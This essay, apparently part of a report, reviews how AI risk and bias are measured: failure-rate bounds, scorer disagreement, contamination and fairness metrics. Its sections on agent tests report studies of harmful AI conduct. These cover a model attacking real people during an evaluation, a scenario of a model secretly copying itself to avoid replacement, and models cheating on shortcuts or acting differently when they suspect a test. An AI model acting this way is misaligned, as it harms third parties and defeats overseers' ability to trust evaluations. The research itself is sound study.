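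In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) worked through the remaining steps for a relatively mild harm, copyright infringement by a chatbot on a medium-sized platform. They multiplied the model's failure rate on a benchmark, 0.6 per cent, by four other figures: the share of queries that try to provoke a failure (about 1 per cent), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2 per cent), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and typical damages (about $31,600). The product is roughly $14,000 a year.

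Only the first of these five factors comes from testing the model. The second is a proxy, because it covers attempts to get round the model's safeguards for any purpose. Yu and colleagues present the total only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If damages were near the top of their range, about $2.9 million, the same failure rate would give an expected loss about 90 times as high.

How often people ask for something can matter more than how often the model complies. Yu and colleagues compiled figures in which the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05 per cent of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent sexual content. Multiplying the two rates gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual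 content, about an 800-fold difference. The paper prints a lower result for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. The calculation assumes that real queries are as hard to refuse as test prompts, and it leaves out severity, which would weigh heavily for self-harm.

The setting also affects how often the model itself fails. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), strong AI agents produced defects in 49 per cent of turns with the baseline context and 0.8 per cent with a carefully engineered one. A defect rate measured in either setting would be badly wrong for the other.

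For such reasons, the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. It proposes breaking a scenario into steps, from the capability to the harm, and estimating a number for each. Readers can then see each guess, but the guesses may still be wrong.

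*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts most safety work on advanced AI models with traditional safety engineering, in which engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that some safeguards belong in the wider system but argues that others belong in the model.

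Their dispute is mainly about where to put safeguards. As a measure of risk, a test of the model alone is more informative when the model scores low. A model that cannot do a task even with the tools and prompting a determined user would bring is unlikely to help anyone do it, but a high score doesn't show how large the risk is.

Attackers make risk harder to measure in a way that accidents seldom do, because an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. If a method has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and can then tell others what worked. An average failure rate over ordinary queries therefore understates what a determined person can achieve.

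Developers can also change how often a model gives harmful answers without meaning to. *SafeStart* (2026) studied language models built from many sub-networks, only some of which process each piece of text. Running fewer of them saves computing power. Among five models, this change alone significantly raised the rate of harmful answers to at least one kind of attack in two and lowered it in two others. A safety result may therefore no longer hold after an operator changes how a model runs, even if the model keeps its name.

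### Failures too rare to count

When failures are rare, an evaluator may not see any. If a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

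After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. A service with that record that handles a million queries a day might fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the upper bound to below one in 1,000 takes approximately 2,995 trials without a failure, a figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives for software that reads financial documents. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

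The bound gives only an upper limit on the true rate, which after 300 clean trials may be one in 200 or zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe this problem with a model they had trained to write more secure code. The original and the retrained model typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, so the test could not be used to tell whether the training had helped.

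Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the detection methods were. If a classifier misses half of all harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent after 300 trials in which it detected none. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may be closer to one trial than to 300.

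*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that self-driving cars would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody builds a vehicle without many precautions, so test miles only add to confidence that engineers already have. The objection is fair and also applies to AI, but the evidence available before testing is usually weaker for AI. An engineer can inspect a brake and calculate the load at which it will fail, but nobody can yet determine a language model's failure rate from its internal numbers.

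Test sets are much smaller than they need to be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models receive each day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that existing tests are about a thousand times too small for rare kinds of harm.

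Jones and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by getting more information from each query. They estimated the probability, however small, that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether an answer was harmful. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small set of queries and extended it to a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

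Reichherzer and colleagues instead altered a model to create versions that fail often, measured their failures, and extrapolated to the original. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method used about 1,000 labelled runs to estimate failure rates of around one in 100,000, which would take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

An error of a factor of ten would make an exhaust test useless, but it is much better than knowing only that a rate lies between zero and 3/n. However, the forecasts depend on the strong assumptions by Jones and colleagues that test queries resemble real ones and that attackers do not adapt. Both methods also estimate only how often a model produces certain text, which would improve the estimate of one of the five factors in the copyright example.

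### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

Skill benchmarks seldom lack failures to measure, since most models get plenty of questions wrong. Even so, evaluators often leave it unclear whether a score represents benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) or generalised accuracy (on all the similar questions that could have been included). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, shows how to estimate each.

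Two models might both average 80 per cent on a 100-question benchmark. The first always answers the same 80 questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly. The second has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. One run gives the first model's accuracy on the benchmark exactly, while the second model's score varies from run to run, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

For generalised accuracy, both models start with a standard error of 4 points. If the evaluator runs the test ten times, the second model's error falls to about 1.3 points. The first model's stays at 4 however often she repeats the test, because the uncertainty comes from which questions the writers happened to choose. To reduce it, she would have to add new questions.

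Real models fall between these extremes. Keller and colleagues estimate where each one falls using generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs). In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that model i answers question j correctly is aᵢ − bⱼ, where aᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance for one of difficulty 2.

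The analyst estimates a separate ability for each model but treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. The spread of those draws gives the variance between questions. Repeated runs on the same question give the variance within questions, which reflects how inconsistent the model is. Psychologists use equations of this form in item response theory, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes as a way to distinguish true ability from test difficulty.

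Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives the main results. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, produced needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Those intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed them. GLMMs narrowed them further but required more assumptions about the data.

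Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer could then conclude that one model did better on the test, but not that it is better at science.

Splitting the variance also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A set of models scored roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on any given question in the table task than in the logic task, but they varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more by adding new questions to the table task and by rerunning the existing questions in the logic task.

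In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Experts who write a test of dangerous knowledge may also misjudge which questions will separate a capable model from a weak one.

Evaluators who use AI models as graders face a similar choice about how far to generalise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a panel of three models that rated language learners' phrasing. The panel's reliability coefficient was 0.93 when the three models were treated as representing capable models in general, and 0.98 when they were treated as the whole instrument. The higher figure holds "only for the narrower claim" about what that panel judges.

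These methods only partly carry over to risk. Generalised accuracy requires some idea of what counts as a similar question. A school syllabus provides that for chemistry, but nobody has a full list of the ways to misuse a chatbot to sample from. And if a test produces no failures, there is no variation to divide up, so a GLMM can't provide a usable failure rate without outside assumptions.

### Crude measures in engineering

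An engineer might find all this excessive. If developers had to agree on the meaning of "harm" first, they might never test anything. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current AI evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and the history of technology partly supports the objection. People used thermometers long before anyone understood heat, and boiler makers relied on simple pressure tests and rules of thumb.

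But people could check those crude measures against outcomes. A thermometer maker could put a thermometer in freezing water and see whether it gave the same reading as last time. When a boiler burst after passing its pressure test, the maker learned that the test was too weak. Yu and colleagues use the freezing point of water to show what AI safety scores lack. A developer who halves a chatbot's toxicity score doesn't know whether users' exposure to harm has halved, because nobody has calibrated the score against what happens to users.

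Such checks can expose an error that no statistical refinement would fix. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used predicted costs as a substitute. Other researchers compared the predictions with patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Black patients had had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them for the same needs, and even a model that predicted costs perfectly could have chosen the wrong people.

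But relying on outcomes to correct errors can allow harm to occur first. Early drug regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The modern requirement for large, planned trials followed failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

The weight the engineers' objection deserves depends on how soon outcomes can be observed. A company can compare its estimate of electricity use with meter readings within a month, and its tests of prompt injection with the attacks it later detects. It can also follow up on the outcomes of decisions about different groups of people, though that may take years. For weapons misuse, there are almost no attacks to compare a score with, so the closest substitute is an intermediate outcome, such as uplift in laboratory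 tasks.

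## Studies of how well safety benchmarks measure

Developers can seldom check a safety score against outcomes, but researchers can examine how the tests are built and whether their results agree. Several teams have done so since 2025, and their findings would give any agency reason to hesitate before writing a particular benchmark into its guidance.

### What benchmark papers define and report

The largest audit covers language-model benchmarks in general, with safety as a small part. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts in machine learning and language processing then reviewed those papers using the same list of questions.

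The most common faults were weak statistics and unrealistic tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often relied on contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.

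The review itself has a reliability problem. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another team might therefore get somewhat different percentages, though it is unlikely to find that most papers use statistical tests. Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

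Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks, 166 of which report a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only result. Under such scoring, a vague remark about how burglars choose houses can count the same as a workable plan for a burglary. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing research, industry standards or usage policies. NIST defines risk by probability and consequence, so most of these benchmarks leave out consequence and give only a rough substitute for probability.

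### How much depends on the scorer

Most safety benchmarks require judging whether each answer is harmful. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually use another language model, called an automated judge. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much this choice matters.

One study took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies, and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer. The scorer includes the judge model, its instructions and the definition of an unsafe answer. The study ran each set of prompts on 13 open models, then used all five scorers to grade the same answers. This gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer, and any difference between scorers on one set of prompts had to come from the scoring.

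| Benchmark | What its scorer looks for | Average score on its own prompts | Share of ForbiddenQuestions answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% | 97% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 57% | About 35% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, with no refusal | 21% | About 45% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 20% | About 12% |
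| HEx-PHI | The degree to which the answer violates a policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | About 29% |

A company that followed NIST's advice to apply benchmarks could have chosen any of the five. Depending on its choice, it could have reported that 12 per cent or 97 per cent of the same answers to the same questions were unsafe. There is also no fixed way to convert one scorer's results into another's. HarmEval rated a much larger share of answers unsafe than StrongREJECT did when each graded answers to its own prompts, but a smaller share when both graded the ForbiddenQuestions answers.

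The 97 per cent rate is a ceiling effect caused mainly by the scorer, which classifies almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe. The scorer produced similarly high rates on the other benchmarks' prompts. Because nearly every model is already at the top of the scale, a developer could make a model much safer without changing its score. Fixing this form of saturation requires a scorer that can distinguish between current models' answers, rather than harder questions.

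Across the experiment, changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in the measured unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small. They also changed the judge model and the definition of harm together, so their results don't show how much of the 15.5 points comes from each. Standards bodies could help by agreeing on a definition if that causes most of the variation, but they would need to test and certify judges if the judge model does.

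There is some evidence that automated judges are unreliable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which such judges overstated the success of attacks three- or fourfold, and in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted their preferences by up to 98 per cent. JailbreakBench's scorer, which has a strict rule about specific details, gave the steadiest results across different prompts. That is partly a strength, but a scorer that marks few answers as unsafe also has less room to vary.

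At the extremes, rankings were more stable than scores. The safest model stayed among the safest three under every combination the researchers compared, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. A buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models would therefore learn little from a single benchmark.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular harms. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their privacy rankings of the models should be more alike than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and for another harm, such as fraud. Only four of the ten categories passed this test. Fraud passed narrowly, with a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between categories within a benchmark. Privacy failed, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.69. Many of the disputed answers explained how something like a data breach works without giving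 usable steps, which some scorers penalise and others allow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same two checks, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks.

### Contamination and the 194,955 questions

Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause, and warn that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. If developers all try to improve their scores on the same test, they will keep the methods that suit that test.

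In a safety test, contamination would make a model look safer than it is. A model might learn to refuse the published prompts but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and placing a "canary string", a unique piece of text, in the public files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data.

A test can also fail by leaving out a risk. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, repeats a count of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covers a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. Caban describes these questions as the "entire public benchmark corpus".

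The figure comes from *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), in which Prandi, Suriani and colleagues compared benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Their corpus combines six benchmarks, but 59 per cent of its questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and another 30 per cent from BBQ, a bias benchmark. The total also overstates the number of test questions, because the 115,700 attributed to MMLU match its full published dataset, which includes almost 100,000 auxiliary questions intended for training.

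Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions into categories, after checking its labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597. They found 17 questions on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. These counts depend heavily on which benchmarks they chose. The six they used do not include SecureBio, which their survey of developers' documents lists as a benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission confidential evaluations, but they wanted to show what developers commonly offer as public evidence.

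Read that way, the result is sound but less surprising. Nobody would expect an exam in law or chemistry to reveal whether a model can hide its actions from a supervisor, and the zero result confirms that it doesn't. A developer that reports only such benchmarks provides no evidence about loss of control, however many questions they contain. But the result does not show that no tests of these abilities exist.

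The review by Yu and colleagues gives a broader view because all 210 of its benchmarks concern safety. Of these, 170 test for a known type of failure with prompts chosen in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of a risk that researchers already understand, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts. Only two look for failures that nobody had predicted. Some imbalance is unavoidable because people can't write questions about failures they haven't imagined, but as a result a model can pass nearly every existing benchmark and still fail in a new way.

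### Tests of what agents do

Many safety tests resemble a questionnaire. The tester briefly describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a choice of answers. In one item, the tester tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model will act.

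The paper's example is a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the tester tells the model that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. A working agent would instead receive a stream of office messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a rival company and an email that mentions tomorrow's update. The agent would have to work out for itself that it faces a moral choice and that copying itself is an option, and it could act through software tools instead of picking an answer.

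The error could go in either direction. An agent might never notice the opportunity described in the questionnaire, or it might do harm while pursuing another goal, without treating the situation as an ethical one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question remains empirically open.

Later evidence supports them. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a questionnaire would not have detected the behaviour.

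Watching an agent work avoids this problem but introduces others. An agent test typically needs a set of tasks, a simulated user or computer system, and a judge. Caban argues that losses at these three stages compound. If the tasks preserve 70 per cent of what the tester wants to measure, the simulation 80 per cent and the judge 75 per cent, the final score retains 42 per cent (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

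The multiplication is a heuristic, as Caban says, and it assumes the losses are independent. If each percentage is a share of the test's tasks, 70 per cent of the tasks survive when all three stages fail on the same ones, but only 25 per cent survive when the failures never overlap. Caban also found no published figure for the judging stage in any of the five test configurations he examined, so nobody can yet calculate the product for a real test.

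The evidence about the separate stages is more useful. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. On one of those benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. In another study, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The models also simulated speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately than speakers of Standard American English.

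For the judging stage, Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. The correction matters most when harm is rare. Two judges who each flag 5 per cent of answers at random will agree on 90.5 per cent of them by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Caban selected the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

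Even a test with good tasks and judges can mislead if the evaluator runs it only once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often produced different outcomes when they repeated a task under identical conditions. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

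The agents often coped with a failed connection to another program but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks and newer models have since been released.

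NIST has been asked to make repeated runs, reworded prompts and deliberate faults basic requirements of its guidance on benchmarks. The proposal also calls for evaluators to report the worst outcomes, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. Evaluators can do all of this with existing tools, so immature science probably doesn't explain why guidance lacks such requirements.

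### Models that suspect a test

Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often state that they recognise an evaluation and occasionally change their behaviour in response. When their behaviour changes, the result loses external validity. Evaluators can look for such statements in a model's written reasoning, but this check may become less dependable. Based on its tests of unreleased models, Britain's AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

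A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, and the size of any change is hard to measure. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic figures linking internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

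Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six models did worse in the tests. Most people would expect the reverse, as with the Volkswagen cars that polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and this effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose.

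A small experiment with a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 to 53 per cent). The two studies may be compatible, because the added line revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task.

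Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a standard margin to every score, since they don't know whether it makes a given model's score too high or too low. They also can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed nothing was real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was attacking real people, and in the simulations it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

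### Good measurements that do not predict harm

Apart from the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen, these audits mostly check benchmarks against definitions, expert opinion or other benchmarks, rather than against injuries or losses. The two benchmarks that agree best about fraud could both miss the kind of help that fraudsters find useful, just as two tools built on arrest records can share a flaw. Hsu and Arnesen compared behaviour with behaviour, and they did not follow what happened to the people affected either.

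Medicine has a well-known example of a valid measurement that failed to predict harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. Heart monitors accurately showed that the drugs reduced these heartbeats. But in a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients given a placebo. The researchers discovered this only because they counted deaths, since an audit of the heart monitors would not have revealed it.

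## Bias: benchmarks, group comparisons and audits

NIST names three benchmarks and several fairness metrics for bias, more than it offers for any of the other three risks. But researchers have not settled on one test. They use the word "bias" for several different harms, and they have to decide what counts as fair treatment before they can measure any of them.

### Kinds of bias

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides bias into representational, quality-of-service and allocational bias. Representational bias is stereotyped or demeaning content, for example bedtime stories in which every engineer is a man. Quality-of-service bias occurs when a system works less well for some people, such as a chatbot that gives sound tax advice in English but makes mistakes in Yoruba. Allocational bias is an unequal distribution of jobs, loans or other opportunities,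 as when a screening tool rejects applicants because of their names.

Each kind of bias requires different data. Evaluators can look for stereotypes in a sample of text, but they have to compare error rates between groups of users to find unequal service, and compare decisions to find unequal allocation. The same work describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. That link would have to be reliable for a stereotype benchmark to give an easy early warning of unfair decisions, and studies since 2024 give little support for using one this way.

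Even a single study can use several definitions of bias. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) counts a model as biased if its output changes when only a person's gender changes, if it gives a stereotyped answer without evidence, or if it assumes a gender when the text gives no clue. Under the first definition, all six models in one of the tests were biased against men, because they rated violence against a male victim as more acceptable. Someone who uses "bias" only for the mistreatment of historically disadvantaged groups would not count that result as bias.

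### The baseline for a disparity

NIST acknowledges in its footnote that a gap between groups may have several plausible baselines. The image generator that shows a woman in 20 of every 100 pictures of a judge shows 30 too few women if the baseline is an equal split. If the baseline is the actual profession, it shows 13 too few in a country where a third of judges are women and 47 too few where two-thirds are. The baseline could also be an ordinary image search, which the user would otherwise have used.

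NIST's examples avoid this dispute by describing people who are worse off than they would be with no AI system, but this standard for harm is narrow. Suppose a company's human recruiters call back white applicants 2 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black applicants, and an AI tool reduces the gap to 1 point. Black applicants are better off, so the remaining gap is not a harm by this standard, even though the tool still treats some of them worse because of their names. A discrimination lawyer would instead compare the Black applicants with the white applicants.

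The standard does cover some cases of poor service. NIST points out that people may trust a system to work as well for them as for everyone else. A Yoruba speaker who relies on the chatbot's faulty tax advice might otherwise have asked an accountant.

### How BBQ and Winogender work

The benchmark that NIST lists as "Bias Benchmark Questions" is better known as BBQ. It consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes, each with an ambiguous and an informative version. An invented ambiguous item might read: "A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old started work at the library on Monday. Who needed help logging in?" The model can choose either person or "can't tell", which is the correct answer. The informative version adds that the 70-year-old logged in at once and then helped the 25-year-old. The correct answer is now the 25-year-old, and a model that still picks the 70-year-old has followed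 a stereotype despite the evidence.

BBQ produces an accuracy score and a separate bias score. Suppose two models each correctly answer "can't tell" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions. In the other ten, the first model always picks the person who fits the stereotype, while the second picks each person five times. Both models are 90 per cent accurate, but only the first model's errors lean towards the stereotype. The bias score measures this lean by doubling the share of definite answers that match the stereotype, subtracting 1 and multiplying the result by the error rate. The first model scores (2 × 1 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.1, and the second scores (2 × 0.5 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.

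According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, yet it may not measure bias. Across 53 models, rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average difference between the correlations was 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This is probably because the right answer follows from the passage alone, so a model with poor reading comprehension gets questions wrong whether or not it has learned the stereotype. If so, a developer could raise the score by improving the model's comprehension.

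This invented sentence illustrates how Winogender, the pronoun test, works: "The electrician told the tenant that she had finished the wiring." The evaluator asks who "she" is, then repeats the question with "he" and "they". The correct answer is always the electrician. If the model chooses the electrician for "he" and the tenant for "she", a stereotype about electricians has probably affected its reading. The test isolates one kind of error, but people rarely ask a chatbot whom a pronoun refers to.

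Researchers had raised doubts about such tests well before NIST recommended them. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues used measurement theory to examine four benchmarks made of paired sentences, including Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they measured and depended on unstated assumptions. CrowS-Pairs, for example, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence saying that people in trailer parks are alcoholics than to the same sentence about people in mansions. A difference could reflect a stereotype about poverty, or it could arise because one of the phrases is more common in the training text.

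### From stereotypes to decisions

A flawed test might still be useful if its scores predicted how models behave in ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They gave seven models, all now old, two abstract tasks, interpreting pronouns and completing fragments such as "accountant is". They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English, and counted how often the models assigned each occupation to a man or a woman.

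Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract measures. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in about three. Results also differed between writing tasks, so low bias in language exercises was little evidence of low bias in bedtime stories.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports a related problem in newer models. Their rankings for gender bias and racial bias within the same benchmark were more alike than their rankings for gender bias from different benchmarks. A model's rank therefore seems to depend more on the test's format than on whether it tests for gender or racial bias. Low agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made, because bias may have many unrelated components. If it does, no single benchmark can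 cover it.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models' stereotypes carry over into their decisions, using Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with elite families. Eight models divided 100 points among outcomes, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a person with each surname. Seven gave elite surnames significantly more points for high-status outcomes than common surnames, with gaps of 7 to 62 points. The models then scored imaginary applicants with identical records but different names for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

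In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was within 0.1 standard deviations, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a difference too small to matter. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model with the 62-point association, was one of them. Results for the other three models were borderline or imprecise. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The records also contained clear evidence of merit, and a stereotype can influence a decision more when such evidence is missing.

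A model can also do well on a bias benchmark and still show bias in its advice or decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. It also cites Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed explicit bias tests still showed stereotyped preferences when comparing two candidates. Because a stereotype score can give a false alarm or false reassurance, evaluators concerned about unfair decisions need to test decisions directly.

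### When fairness metrics conflict

Anyone testing decisions for bias must again choose a baseline, this time by choosing a metric. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 are qualified in group A but only 20 in group B. A screening tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
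| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 24% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool satisfies two of the metrics that NIST lists, equal opportunity and equalised odds, because its error rates are the same for both groups. It fails demographic parity, another metric on the list, because it accepts 45 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other. Accepted applicants from group A are also more likely to be qualified (40 of 45) than those from group B (16 of 24). An employer who interviews them might wrongly conclude that the tool is too lenient towards group B.

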